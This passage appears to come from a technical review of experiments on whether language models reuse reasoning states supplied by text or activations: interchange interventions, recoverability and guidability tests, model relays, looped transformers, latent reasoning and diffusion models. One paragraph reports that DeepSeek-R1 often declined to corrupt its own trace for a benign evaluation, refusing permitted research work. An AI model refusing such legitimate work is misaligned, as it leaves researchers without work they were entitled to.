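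Dalton tried to change the carry in three ways, using problems where a different carry should alter exactly one digit. The simplest was to push the activations along the direction that the probe associated with a carry. The counterfactual answer was no more likely after this push than after one of the same size in a random direction.

The next method, distributed alignment search, learns which part of the activations to exchange between two problems with opposite carries. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested it on 64 others. The exchange produced the complete predicted answer in one of these pairs (1.6%) for the supervised checkpoint and eight (12.5%) for the final one. In the supervised checkpoint, the other digits stayed the same in only 62.5% of cases, even though the exchange covered about half of the activation at the chosen point and had been trained to change nothing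 else.

The last method, activation patching, replaces activations without learning which part to exchange. At layer 27, Dalton copied the activations of the eight tokens just before the target column from one problem into another. The patch did not produce the predicted answer in any of the 64 test pairs. In 15 pairs of naturally written traces, the patch made the predicted digit somewhat more likely, but it had much less effect on the complete answer.

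The final checkpoint had a higher success rate with the learned exchange, but seven in eight attempts still failed, so this is not good evidence that post-training created a controllable carry. The failures also don't show that the model works without an internal carry, because the carry may be spread over more tokens and layers than Dalton changed, or stored in a form that these methods cannot isolate. Other experiments have successfully swapped hidden states in different tasks.

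A simpler possibility is that the model took the carry from the written line. In the learned exchange, Dalton gave the model column-by-column work in which each line stated the carry in words, and changed the activations but not the text, so the original carry was still available there.

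## Unfinished reasoning handed to another model

Dalton's checkpoints had to answer as soon as a trace stopped. A model that takes over another model's unfinished work would normally go on reasoning. Because that work may be unsound, the model needs to be able to build on good reasoning and abandon bad reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested these two abilities separately in 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had fine-tuned all 15 to write long thinking drafts, using supervised training on a stronger model's traces, reinforcement learning or both.

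### Recovering from a distraction

The recoverability test has four steps:

1. The model solves a mathematics problem alone. The experimenters keep the problem only if the answer is right.
2. They cut the model's reasoning at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
3. They add the words "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different problem.
4. The model continues its draft from there. The run succeeds if the final answer to the original problem is right.

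On 200 problems that every model had solved in all eight unaided attempts, the average success rate after the distraction was 74.9%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Average on five mathematics benchmarks | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |

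Li and Goyal conclude that stronger models are often more fragile, but it is safer to say that benchmark scores don't predict recoverability. The six weakest models on the benchmarks recovered 84% of the time and the five strongest 72%, but the strongest group averages 81% without AM-Thinking-32B. Post-training evidently affects recoverability a great deal, because AM-Thinking-32B and QwQ-32B started from the same base model.

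A model can recover by returning to its earlier partial work or by solving the problem again from the question. The position of the distraction helps to separate these. At 0%, the model has no earlier work to return to, and the average success rate was 56%. At 20%, it was 77%. This looks like a benefit from the model's own intermediate results, but another experiment suggests a simpler cause. When the researchers kept only the opening paragraph of the original reasoning before the distraction, the average at 0% rose to about 85%. That paragraph usually just restates the question. Most of the recovery therefore seems to need a reminder of the problem and not a half-finished solution. (The change also raised some scores at later positions, where the retained reasoning should already have included the opening paragraph, so it may have altered something else as well.)

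Failures are ambiguous too. In the insertion test on equations, a model that solves the foreign equation has continued faithfully. Li and Goyal insert similar material but score only the answer to the original problem, so a model fails whether it finishes the inserted problem or solves neither. The 33.4% for AM-Thinking-32B could therefore reflect a strong tendency to continue from whatever text comes last.

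Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "recoverable" in a different sense in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They resampled from the last valid step of a model's own failed traces and found a correct answer in over 20% of cases.

### Building on a stronger model's opening

The guidability test gives the model good reasoning instead. Li and Goyal choose problems that the model solved in at most one of eight attempts. They give the model the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's correct trace as part of its own draft and let it continue. The stronger models, called guides, are DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B. Five of the 15 models solved too many of the problems alone to be tested this way, so the test covers the other ten.

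Because the problems were hard, the models are less likely to have reached correct answers by re-solving them. On problems that the models had solved eight times out of eight, they succeeded 98–99.7% of the time when given a guide's opening, as expected whether or not they used it. This result shows only that unfamiliar text from another model does little harm when a model can solve the problem anyway, although Li and Goyal take it as evidence that such text is not the obstacle on hard problems.

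The filter is imperfect because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model can solve a problem. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, it has a 37% chance of succeeding at most once in eight attempts. Some of these problems will enter the test, and the model will sometimes solve them from scratch. A second set of unaided attempts on the selected problems would show how often.

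On the problems that were hard for all ten models, average success ranged from 3.0% for R1-Qwen-1.5B to 9.2% for R1-Qwen-32B, both from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series. When each model had its own set of hard problems, the average was 26.7%. These sets are easier because they include problems that other models could solve.

Li and Goyal conclude that the models fail to use guidance. However, as with Xin's box puzzles, a model could use every supplied step and still fail because the remaining steps are too hard for it. Low guidability is therefore weaker evidence that a model ignored the supplied steps than high guidability is that it used them.

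### When the prefix already contains the answer

High guidability may not show that the next model continued the reasoning, because that model may only have copied an answer already in the prefix (the part of a trace before the cut). A reasoning model often finds the answer well before the end of its draft and spends the rest checking it, so a longer prefix is more likely to contain the answer.

Li and Goyal checked for this. In the table, "correct" is the percentage of runs that ended in the right answer on each model's own hard problems, and "present" is the percentage of prefixes in which the guide had already derived that answer.

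| Share of guide's trace | R1-Qwen-1.5B: correct | Present | R1-Llama-8B: correct | Present | R1-Qwen-32B: correct | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.6 | 7.7 | 20.8 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 23.1 | 17.2 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 19.7 | 6.1 |
| 60% | 33.2 | 31.3 | 40.0 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 12.4 |
| 80% | 43.0 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 34.8 | 31.2 | 22.6 |

Subtracting "present" from "correct" gives the minimum share of runs that succeeded without the answer in the prefix. For R1-Llama-8B given a fifth of the guide's trace, this is 15.4%. In those runs the model had to reason further to reach the answer, though it may sometimes have solved the problem from scratch instead of continuing the trace. For R1-Qwen-1.5B given 80% of the trace, the difference is negative, so the model must have failed in at least 7% of the runs where the answer was already there. Li and Goyal report that models sometimes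 reject a correct derivation and switch to a wrong one.

They checked programming problems differently, by closing the thinking draft right after the guide's text, which forced the model to write its program at once. With 80% of the guide's trace, three of the seven models tested did at least as well when forced to answer as when free to continue reasoning. R1-Qwen-1.5B, for example, solved 66.0% of the problems when forced to answer and 60.8% when free to continue.

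Li and Goyal conclude from this that models cannot genuinely continue from the guide's text, but the results differ with shorter prefixes. Given 20% of the trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 10.4% of problems when forced and 29.4% when free. Success under forcing also doesn't rule out reuse, since turning an unfinished plan into a working program may take several more steps.

When Cheng and colleagues had receivers respond immediately, the receivers rarely solved AIME problems before the answer appeared in the prefix. When the receivers were allowed to continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came from prefixes that did not yet contain the answer. Some of these were for problems the receivers could solve alone, so the researchers looked separately at problems that a receiver had failed without any prefix.

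They found 494 cases in which such a receiver first answered correctly before the answer appeared in the prefix. With the help of a language model, they classed 235 of these prefixes as supplying an approach (such as a useful way to split the problem into cases), 234 as supplying concrete progress (such as a derived equation), and 25 as mixed or unclear. The researchers checked 50 of the labels by hand and agreed with 42. The prefixes with concrete progress come closest to supplying a state, while an approach can help a model solve the whole problem from the start.

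This is some of the better evidence that models build on another model's partial work, but the method gives each receiver several chances. Cheng and colleagues tried ten successively longer prefixes and recorded the first success. If a receiver had a 10% chance of success each time, unrelated to the prefix, it would succeed at least once in 65% of cases. (They took a majority vote over several samples at each length, which makes lucky successes rarer.)

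A prefix can also reveal an answer in parts. In ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the answer is a grid of several entries. When a receiver was forced to answer and succeeded, its first success came before the complete grid had appeared in the prefix in 40% of cases. But across all the forced successes, the prefix already contained an average of 83% of the entries at the first success. When receivers could continue reasoning, the average was only 38%, so they had much more left to work out.

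### Teachers, reinforcement learning and training data

The 15 models differ in too many ways to show what causes poor recoverability, so Li and Goyal trained their own. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from one of three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students reached similar benchmark and guidability scores, but those trained on AM-Thinking's traces recovered significantly less often after 300 training steps. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same weakness.

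The students resembled their teachers, although no trace in the training data ended in a wrong answer. A developer who filters traces only by correctness would miss this effect. Li and Goyal attribute it to reasoning style but do not identify which feature of the style is responsible.

They then applied reinforcement learning to the two smaller students of AM-Thinking. Recoverability rose by between 15.3% and 28.9%, which closed the gap with the other students. Benchmark scores rose by between 5.4% and 7.6%, and guidability by between 8.3% and 8.7%. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that supervised training shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning exposes it to failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them.

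The gain in recoverability is much larger than the gain in general ability, so greater accuracy alone probably doesn't explain it. The gain in guidability could just reflect better problem solving. Training that rewards right answers may make models quicker to drop supplied text that leads to a different answer. Xiong and colleagues' comparison of R1-32B and OR1 is consistent with this, since the model with additional reinforcement learning followed altered conclusions less often.

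The amount of training data had a less direct effect. Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on either about 600 or 800 selected difficult examples or at least 8,000 examples of mixed quality. The small sets made recoverability erratic, though not always poor. Checkpoints trained on them could differ widely in how often they recovered despite similar benchmark scores, which did not happen with the larger sets.

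### A relay between two models

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested handovers without selecting hard problems. Two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3-4B and Llama 3.1-70B, wrote solutions to 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. The researchers cut each solution at an early, middle and late point, then gave the question and the fragment to a smaller instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3-1B or Llama 3.1-8B. The fragment was part of a new request, so the finishing model could easily start the solution over.

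The cuts depend on the sender's confidence, not directly on length. The logarithm of a token's probability is close to zero for a confident choice and strongly negative for an uncertain one. The 25% cut comes where the running total of these logarithms reaches a quarter of the total for the whole solution. Suppose a four-token solution has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25. The running totals are −0.11, −0.80, −0.90 and −2.29, so the 25% cut falls after the second token and the 50% and 75% cuts both fall after the last. A "75%" fragment can therefore contain almost any share of the text.

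Lu and colleagues compare the results mainly with the sender's accuracy, which was 68.1% for Gemma 3-4B and 60.8% for Llama 3.1-70B. They also report the control they need, the finishing model's accuracy when working alone, which was 36.3% for Gemma 3-1B and 47.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy after the handover, with the change from these solo scores in brackets.

| Sender | Finishing model | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
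|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | Gemma 3-1B | 41.8% (+5.5) | 49.9% (+13.6) | 55.3% (+19.0) |
| Gemma 3-4B | Llama 3.1-8B | 43.6% (−4.2) | 53.2% (+5.5) | 63.8% (+16.0) |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Gemma 3-1B | 36.2% (−0.1) | 38.5% (+2.2) | 42.0% (+5.7) |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3.1-8B | 42.2% (−5.6) | 46.3% (−1.5) | 50.1% (+2.3) |

By this comparison, an early fragment made Llama 3.1-8B perform worse, whichever model wrote it. If the model had ignored the fragment, its score should have stayed near 47.8%, so the fragment evidently had some influence, though it may only have disrupted the model.

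The control also weakens Lu and colleagues' main conclusion, that handovers work much better within a model family. At the 75% cut, the average gain was 10.6 points within a family and 10.9 points across families. Within-family handovers had a small advantage at the earlier cuts, but two pairs of each kind are weak evidence. The choice of sender made a larger difference, as Gemma 3-4B's fragments helped both finishing models far more than Llama 3.1-70B's did.

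The gains at the 75% cut are also the hardest to interpret, because Lu and colleagues did not check whether the fragments already contained the answer.

Lu and colleagues scored the steps with a process reward model, which rates how plausible each step of a solution is. The average score for Gemma 3-1B rose only from 0.790 alone to 0.803 with the longest fragments from Gemma 3-4B, while its accuracy rose by 19 points. With fragments from Llama 3.1-70B, the average stayed below the score for Gemma 3-1B alone, wherever the fragments were cut. These averages include the sender's steps, so they don't isolate the quality of the finishing model's reasoning. Lu and colleagues also discuss coherence in terms of "cross-model degradation", which is the relative drop from the sender's accuracy. Neither measures whether the first new step follows from the last supplied one.

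### Scoring reuse by help and harm

*Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) compares each receiver model's answer with the one it gives unaided. Four sender models wrote complete reasoning traces for questions in arithmetic, science, logic and common sense. Two senders were general-purpose models, Gemma 3-27B and Llama 3.1-8B, and two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-14B. Ten small models acted as receivers.

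The reusability score uses only questions that the sender answered correctly. If the receiver is wrong when it works alone, it gets the sender's trace, and the question counts as "helped" if the receiver then answers correctly. If the receiver is right alone, it gets a corrupted version of the trace, with a few steps changed so as to lead to a wrong answer. The question counts as "harmed" if the receiver then answers wrongly. The score is

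100 × (helped + harmed) / number of questions.

Suppose one receiver, working alone, gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong. Correct traces fix 45 of its wrong answers, and corrupted traces overturn 10 of its right ones. Another receiver gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Correct traces fix 15 of its wrong answers, and corrupted traces overturn 40 of its right ones. Adding the fixed and overturned answers gives both pairings a score of 55, although the first reflects mostly help and the second mostly harm. The receiver can make either kind of change without continuing any calculation, because a complete trace normally includes the conclusion.

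Verifiability measures only whether final answers match. It is the share of all questions on which the receiver, given the trace, gives the same answer as the sender.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that more accurate senders did not have more reusable traces. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning had 81% accuracy and a reusability of 84, while DeepSeek-R1 had 94% accuracy and a reusability of 67. They compared how the senders ranked on each measure using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged −0.53 between accuracy and reusability over five benchmarks, and 0.20 between accuracy and verifiability.

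Four senders make only six pairs, so these correlations are very uncertain. The sets of questions also differ, because a less accurate sender contributes only those it could solve. According to a later version of the study, DeepSeek-R1 often declined to corrupt its own trace and returned a correct one. If it also did so in the original experiment, these refusals lowered its reusability score.

The later version, with seven receivers, scores help and harm separately. On GSM8K, receivers corrected 73% of their wrong answers when given correct traces, and changed 49% of their right answers to wrong ones when given corrupted traces. Help depended mainly on the receiver, varying by 50 points across receivers and six across senders. Harm depended more on the sender, though DeepSeek-R1's refusals contribute to that difference. Phi-4-14B resisted corrupted traces best on all four benchmarks in this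 version, ahead of Llama 3.1-70B, so a larger receiver was not necessarily safer.

### What each design can detect

| Design | What it can detect | Another reason for a high score | Another reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability (Li and Goyal) | Resistance to irrelevant reasoning | Solving the problem again | Getting lost without following the distraction |
| Guidability (Li and Goyal) | Use of good partial work | Answer already in the prefix | Remaining steps too hard |
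| Relay (Lu and colleagues) | Net benefit over working alone | Answer already in the fragment | Disruption by unfamiliar text |
| Reusability (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Influence of good and bad traces combined | Copying the conclusion | Failure to corrupt the trace |
| Verifiability (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Final-answer match | Both models know the answer | Errors in reading the trace or formatting the answer |

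These scores would be more informative about continuation if the tests included a counterfactual target. In the recoverability test, the experimenters could compare each wrong answer with the answer to the distracting problem. In the guidability test, they could change one intermediate number in the guide's derivation, cut the trace before the answer appears, and calculate the result that the changed number implies.

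## Hidden states: moving a state from one run to another

Activations can carry a state from one run to another without any text. In an interchange intervention, the model processes two inputs in two runs, the donor and the recipient. The experimenter copies activations from the donor into the matching place in the recipient, which then continues with its own text unchanged. The counterfactual target is the continuation that would be right if the recipient were in the donor's state.

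Dalton's attempts to exchange a carry this way mostly failed, but the method has worked much better when the model never writes down its state.

### A machine with two states

A Mealy machine reads one input symbol at a time. Its current state and the input together determine its next state and its output. If qₖ is the state after step k, aₖ the input and yₖ the output, then

qₖ = δ(qₖ₋₁, aₖ) and yₖ = λ(qₖ₋₁, aₖ),

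where δ and λ are entries in a table. A machine with two states, A and B, could have this table:

| Current state | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B | 1 |
| A | 1 | A | 0 |
| B | 0 | A | 0 |
| B | 1 | A | 0 |

Suppose the machine starts in A. The recipient's inputs are 0, 0, 0, 1 and the donor's are 1, 0, 0, 1, so only the first input differs.

| Step | Recipient: state and output | Donor: state and output |
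|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, 1 | A, 0 |
| 2 | A, 0 | B, 1 |
| 3 | B, 1 | A, 0 |
| 4 | A, 0 | A, 0 |

When an experimenter copies the donor's state into the recipient after step 1, the model will follow the donor's column from step 2 if it uses the copied state, and stay in the recipient's column if it ignores that state. The columns agree at step 4 because input 1 leads to A from either state.

If the second input had been 1, the columns would have agreed from step 2 onwards, and the test could not have distinguished between them. A pair of inputs is eligible only if the two continuations differ somewhere.

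### One vector and 24 further steps

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, gave machines with 4, 6 or 8 states to small looped transformers that they trained from scratch. An ordinary transformer passes its input once through a stack of different layers. A looped transformer passes it through the same block of layers many times. If E represents the input, B the block and Xʳ all the activations after loop r, then

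Xʳ = B(Xʳ⁻¹ + E), with X⁰ = 0.

The input contains the starting state, the machine's whole table and up to 32 input symbols. At each symbol, the model must predict the machine's new state and output, but neither is added to the text. Each symbol has its own vector of 128 numbers, which the model updates in every loop.

The models learned to work through the sequence one symbol per loop. The answer for the first symbol became correct after loop 1, the answer for the second after loop 2, and so on, so the researchers knew when each state first appeared.

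They built 256 pairs of inputs. The two inputs in each pair had the same machine and the same symbols from the ninth onwards, but their first eight symbols differed and left the machine in different states. After loop 8, they copied the donor's vector for the eighth symbol into the recipient and changed nothing else. They counted only the 237 pairs in which the two continuations differed somewhere.

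In each of ten models, the recipient followed the donor's continuation in all 237 pairs, with every state and output correct for the remaining 24 symbols. The recipient's own first eight symbols were still in the input and E entered the calculation again at every loop, so in principle the model could have recovered its original state. When Zhou and colleagues copied a recipient's own vector back into the same place, no prediction changed, so the copying itself did no damage.

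This is very strong evidence that the models compute later steps from the state they are given, but the test was easier than "24 further steps" suggests, because different states often merge, as in the two-state example. In a similar set of 256 pairs, with the swap at symbol 16, the correct answers differed in 242 pairs one step later, 143 pairs four steps later and 35 pairs sixteen steps later. Most of the evidence about which state the models used therefore comes from the first few steps after the swap. The ten models also received the same pairs, so the result does not amount to 2,370 independent trials.

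The perfect score also depends on reading each answer as soon as it appears, the ninth after loop 9 and the last after loop 32. When the researchers read all the answers after loop 32, at most one pair in any model matched the donor's whole continuation. The swap did not cause this, because even in undisturbed runs the models lost answers they had computed earlier, and only 38% of these answers were still right after loop 32.

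### Keeping an answer and reusing its state

These ten models lost their early answers because their training did not reward keeping them. Zhou and colleagues scored only the answer to the last symbol, after as many loops as there were symbols. In three models trained this way, the last answer was right in every case after loop 32, in 61% of cases after loop 33, and in 22% after loop 64.

Either of two small changes to the training almost removed the problem. In the first, the researchers scored one randomly chosen symbol per example after the last loop, so an early answer had to stay readable until then. In the second, they kept scoring the last symbol but varied the number of loops. After loop 64, three models trained the first way still had 99.8% of their last answers right, and three trained the second way had 97.9%.

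Some models with adaptive computation stop updating a position when its answer seems settled. This assumes that a state is finished once its answer is correct and stays correct. To test this assumption, Zhou and colleagues saved each symbol's vector at the loop where its answer first appeared and wrote the same vector back after every later loop. The other symbols continued to update and could still read the frozen vectors. The table shows how often, in percent, the answer to the last symbol was right.

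| Training | No freezing | Frozen when the answer appears | Frozen two loops later | Frozen four loops later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbol scored | 100 | 4.1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Number of loops varied | 99.9 | 6.3 | 87.2 | 99.8 |

Six models trained in the original way also collapsed, to between 1.6% and 11.5%. For the models trained on random symbols, all 32 answers were right in every example when the researchers stored each answer outside the models and let the vectors keep changing. The frozen answers therefore did not cause the collapse.

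The first errors appeared at the third symbol. At loop 3, its update uses the vectors that the first three symbols had after loop 2. These differ from an undisturbed run only in that the first symbol has missed one update, which would have come after its answer was already correct. In the models trained in the original way, that missing update lowered accuracy at the third symbol to 68%, and errors then accumulated along the sequence.

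Zhou and colleagues conclude that a state becomes reusable only two to four loops after its answer becomes readable. That is hard to reconcile with their own swap, in which a vector taken at exactly the loop where its answer appeared controlled everything that followed. The copied vector kept updating after the swap, whereas freezing held it fixed, so a state can be ready to use but unfit to be stored unchanged. The researchers suggest this may be because the model receives no direct information about the order of the symbols or the number of loops so far, and so may use the changes in a vector to determine the place of later symbols.

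A delayed swap gives cleaner evidence that a readable state may be unusable. The researchers used six models trained to have every answer correct after the last loop. They inserted a donor's vector for symbol 16 at loop 20, four loops late, and checked whether symbol 17 then followed the donor. In some runs, they also reset the vector for symbol 17 to its value at loop 16, before the model had computed that symbol's answer.

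| Donor vector inserted at loop 20 | Symbol 17 left alone | Symbol 17 reset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.2% |
| Taken from the donor at loop 16 | 0% | 94.6% |
| Taken from the donor at loop 20 | 0% | 26.3% |

Without the reset, the late swap had no effect, because the model had already computed the answer at symbol 17 from the original state and kept it. With the reset, the vector from loop 16 worked as well as it did in an ordinary swap. The vector from loop 20 added almost nothing, even though the model's output layer could still decode the correct state and output from it in every pair. Resetting a vector is a drastic change, and the test covers only one step at one place in the sequence.

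Zhou and colleagues also found the freezing result in a maze-solving network that other researchers had trained specifically to keep its solutions. The network normally solved all 32 small test mazes. When they froze each cell's activations as soon as that cell's answer settled, it solved none. When they waited two more loops before freezing, it solved 28, and when they waited four, it solved all 32.

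### Swapping latent reasoning steps

Some language models replace written reasoning with latent steps, internal vectors that the model computes one after another before it answers. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies CODI, a method that trains a single network both to write out its steps and to replace them with six latent steps. Training pushes the activations just before the answer to be similar in the two cases. The paper's main model was a three-layer transformer trained on the test task itself.

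The task is a chain of multiplications modulo 50. The first state s₁ is the first input, and each later state is

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the state after the second input is 55, or 5 modulo 50, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. With the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the state after the second input is 22 and the answer is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, or 39 modulo 50. Both runs have the same last input, so moving the state 22 into the first run should change its answer from 21 to 39.

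Liang and Pan made such swaps at the marker that opens the latent steps, at each latent step, and at the closing marker. In a separate experiment, they let the answer position read only one of these positions. The table shows the results of both experiments, in percent.

| Position | Swap changed the answer | Swap gave the donor's answer | Accuracy when only this position was readable |
|---|---|---|---|
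| Opening marker | 98.7 | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Latent step 1 | 97.5 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Latent step 2 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Latent step 5 | — | 0.5 | 47 |
| Latent step 6 | — | 0 | 28 |

At the second latent step, the swap changed 91% of the answers, but about a fifth of all runs ended in an answer that belonged to neither input. The share of changed answers therefore overstates how often the model continued correctly from the donor's state.

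When the answer position could read only the opening marker, accuracy was just 4.9%, so it could get almost nothing from the marker directly. But swapping the marker's hidden state gave the donor's answer nine times in ten, so the latent steps must have picked up the new state and carried it forward. The model also could not re-solve the problem at the answer position. With the two markers and all six latent steps blocked, that position could still read the original inputs, but accuracy fell to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing among 50 numbers.

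Liang and Pan interpret the failed late swaps as a sign that the later latent steps are no longer the main route to the answer. The failures don't show that those steps lack a usable state. A simple classifier could read the intermediate state from all six steps, and when only the fifth was available to the answer position, the model was still right 47% of the time. A swap at the fifth step leaves the original state in the first four, and the model apparently relies on those instead. To find out what the later steps can do, an experimenter would have to replace several steps together.

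Longer chains left fewer intermediate states to swap. With four or more operations, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate states from the latent steps. They attribute this to the arithmetic, which often makes earlier states irrelevant. If the last input is 25, for example, the answer is 26 for every odd state and 1 for every even one. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge states like this, giving the same result for different states. When the modulus was a prime number such as 41, no input merged states, but accuracy dropped sharply and they could no longer read even the last intermediate state.

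Whether the intermediate states could be read also depended on what the model learned from. On chains of 31 operations, the late states remained readable when the researchers stopped matching the activations of the two modes, but not when they also removed the training on written steps.

### When written reasoning undoes a transplant

Neither of these models could write out its work after a swap, but gemma-4-26b could in the story transplant of *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. The researchers used the released instruction-tuned model without training it further.

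The prompt placed three to five objects in named locations and described two swaps. For example, the ball might start in the attic, the cup in the cellar and the key in the garden. In the recipient's history, the attic and cellar swap contents, and then the cellar and garden do. In the donor's history, the attic and garden swap contents first, and the second swap is the same.

| Object | Recipient's true final state | Donor's final state |
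|---|---|---|
| Ball | Garden | Cellar |
| Cup | Attic | Garden |
| Key | Cellar | Attic |

The researchers copied activations only for the sentence describing the second swap, from the ninth of the model's 30 layers upward. That sentence is identical in both histories, so its activations could bring in the donor's state without bringing in different words. An earlier design had failed because the histories differed in the last swap. The transplant moved every affected object, but the model then also reported the donor's swap when asked what the last swap had been, so the intervention had in effect replaced the text.

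When the model had to answer immediately, it named the donor's location after the transplant in 28–59% of questions, depending on the number of objects and how the first swap differed. In a control, the researchers wrote the recipient's own activations back, and the model still mistakenly named the donor's location in 13–39% of questions. The published counts add up to 312 of 738 answers (42%) naming the donor's location with the transplant and 162 of 738 (22%) in the control. The transplanted state influenced the answers, but far less reliably than in the looped transformers.

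The transplant left the rest of the model's knowledge of the history intact. When asked which locations the first swap had named, the model always gave the recipient's real ones. When the prompt also stated the correct final arrangement, the model answered correctly in 246 of 288 cases, so it usually followed the state written in the text over the one transplanted into its activations.

The researchers then chose 40 histories, 24 with three objects and 16 with four, in which the transplant had changed the model's answer to the donor's location. They repeated the transplant but let the model reason in writing before answering. One reply ran out of space. Of the other 39, 38 gave the object's true location (all 23 with three objects and 15 of the 16 with four).

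In its written reasoning, the model restated the starting arrangement, applied both swaps in order and then answered. This is direct evidence that it re-solved the problem, and it is stronger because the same transplant had controlled the immediate answer in every history chosen. The only visible effect of the transplanted state was longer reasoning, which averaged 203 tokens with the transplant and 135 without it for three objects, and 210 and 165 for four.

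However, two swaps are easy to redo, and the prompt contained everything needed to redo them. The researchers argue that reasoning can undo a transplant only when the text contains enough information to reconstruct the state. For contrast, they have the model count a long row of identical items. If the recipient run has 20 items, the donor run has 30 and five more follow, a model that continues from the donor's count should answer 35 instead of 25. Copying the donor's activations for the last eight to twelve items produced exactly the predicted count in 10 of 13 tests with gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 with gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 with gpt-oss-120b, all without written reasoning.

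A written note helps little in a row of identical items, because the model cannot tell which item the note refers to. Across 77 models tested with and without reasoning, the median change in how far they could count was zero. This result fits the argument, but it is indirect evidence about how reasoning would affect a transplanted count.

### Correcting an answer in a diffusion model

Gemma could escape the transplanted state because it wrote its reasoning afterwards. In a diffusion language model, by contrast, the reasoning can already be there, with only the answer left to fill in. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order, so part of the answer can also appear before the reasoning is complete. Usually, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in.

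In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) tested three released instruction-tuned models of this type (Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA) without further training. The prompts had separate areas for evidence, a rationale (the model's written reasoning) and an answer. On 150 multiple-choice questions, the evidence arrived at step 20 of 32, when much of the text was already fixed. At step 24, the researchers blanked out either the answer alone or both the rationale and the answer, then let the model fill in what was missing.

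With correct evidence, the models answered 41.3% of the questions correctly when nothing was reopened, 55.6% when only the answer was reopened, and 96.7% when both the answer and the rationale were reopened (the full reset). Evidence that supported a wrong answer lowered accuracy. After the full reset, the models chose that wrong answer 90% of the time, so the reset made them follow the current evidence whether or not it was true.

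The old rationale was therefore acting as a state. Liao and Li also moved rationales between runs, copying the visible text rather than the activations. They gave two runs on the same question opposite evidence early on. Just before the model rebuilt its answer, they replaced the first run's rationale with the second's and left the first run's evidence in place. In runs with correct evidence, a rationale built on false evidence lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 54.0%. In runs with false evidence, a rationale built on correct evidence raised accuracy from 29.1% to 48.2%.

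The average shift towards the donor's answer was 17.8 points. Liao and Li emphasise a larger figure, 28.3 points, which compares the donor's rationale with the same tokens in random order. Together, the two figures imply that the shuffled rationale moved answers 10.5 points the other way, towards the evidence in the prompt. Part of the larger figure therefore comes from the model following that evidence more freely when the rationale is nonsense. The shuffled control still suggests that the model did not merely pick out a word from the donor's text, although shuffling would also break up an answer of several tokens.

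The strength of the effect depended on the model and the type of question. On 100 questions with short free-form answers, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Only the answer reopened | Rationale and answer reopened | New start with the evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| LLaDA | 8 | 54 | 57 |
| iLLaDA | 4 | 67 | 70 |

For LLaDA and iLLaDA, reopening the answer barely helped while the old rationale remained. Dream used the new evidence equally well in all three conditions, although its old rationale had hurt its performance on the multiple-choice questions.

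The last two columns are close because a full reset discards the earlier state, including any part that was right, and essentially starts a new solution. On a set of arithmetic problems, when correct evidence arrived early, Dream got 64% of answers right if only the answer was reopened and 38% if the rationale was reopened as well. Liao and Li tried a smaller repair, reopening only the rationale tokens that most influenced the answer. On 50 development questions with two of the models, accuracy was 46% when only the answer was reopened, 70% when the top three-quarters of these tokens were reopened, and 99% after a full reset, so keeping even a quarter of the old rationale left many answers wrong.

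## Training models to use a state they are given

The models in the experiments so far had mostly learned to give correct answers or to imitate ordinary solutions, so if they used a supplied state, that was a by-product of their training. Some researchers have tried to train models more directly to use one. The argument for doing so is that some models can state the right intermediate result and still fail the next step.

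### The gap and the rescue rate

Zhang and Lu found such cases with counting questions that accompany SpaceConflict, their benchmark of claims about photographed and filmed scenes. In one example, a picture shows a single cabinet, and the prompt describes two imaginary changes: add two cabinets, then add three. The three separate requests are then:

- **Starting count:** how many cabinets are there now? (1)
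- **Unaided result:** how many are there after both changes? (6)
- **Aided result:** how many are there after both changes, if the starting count is exactly 1? (6)

Qwen3.5-9B answered 1, 5 and 6, so only its unaided result was wrong.

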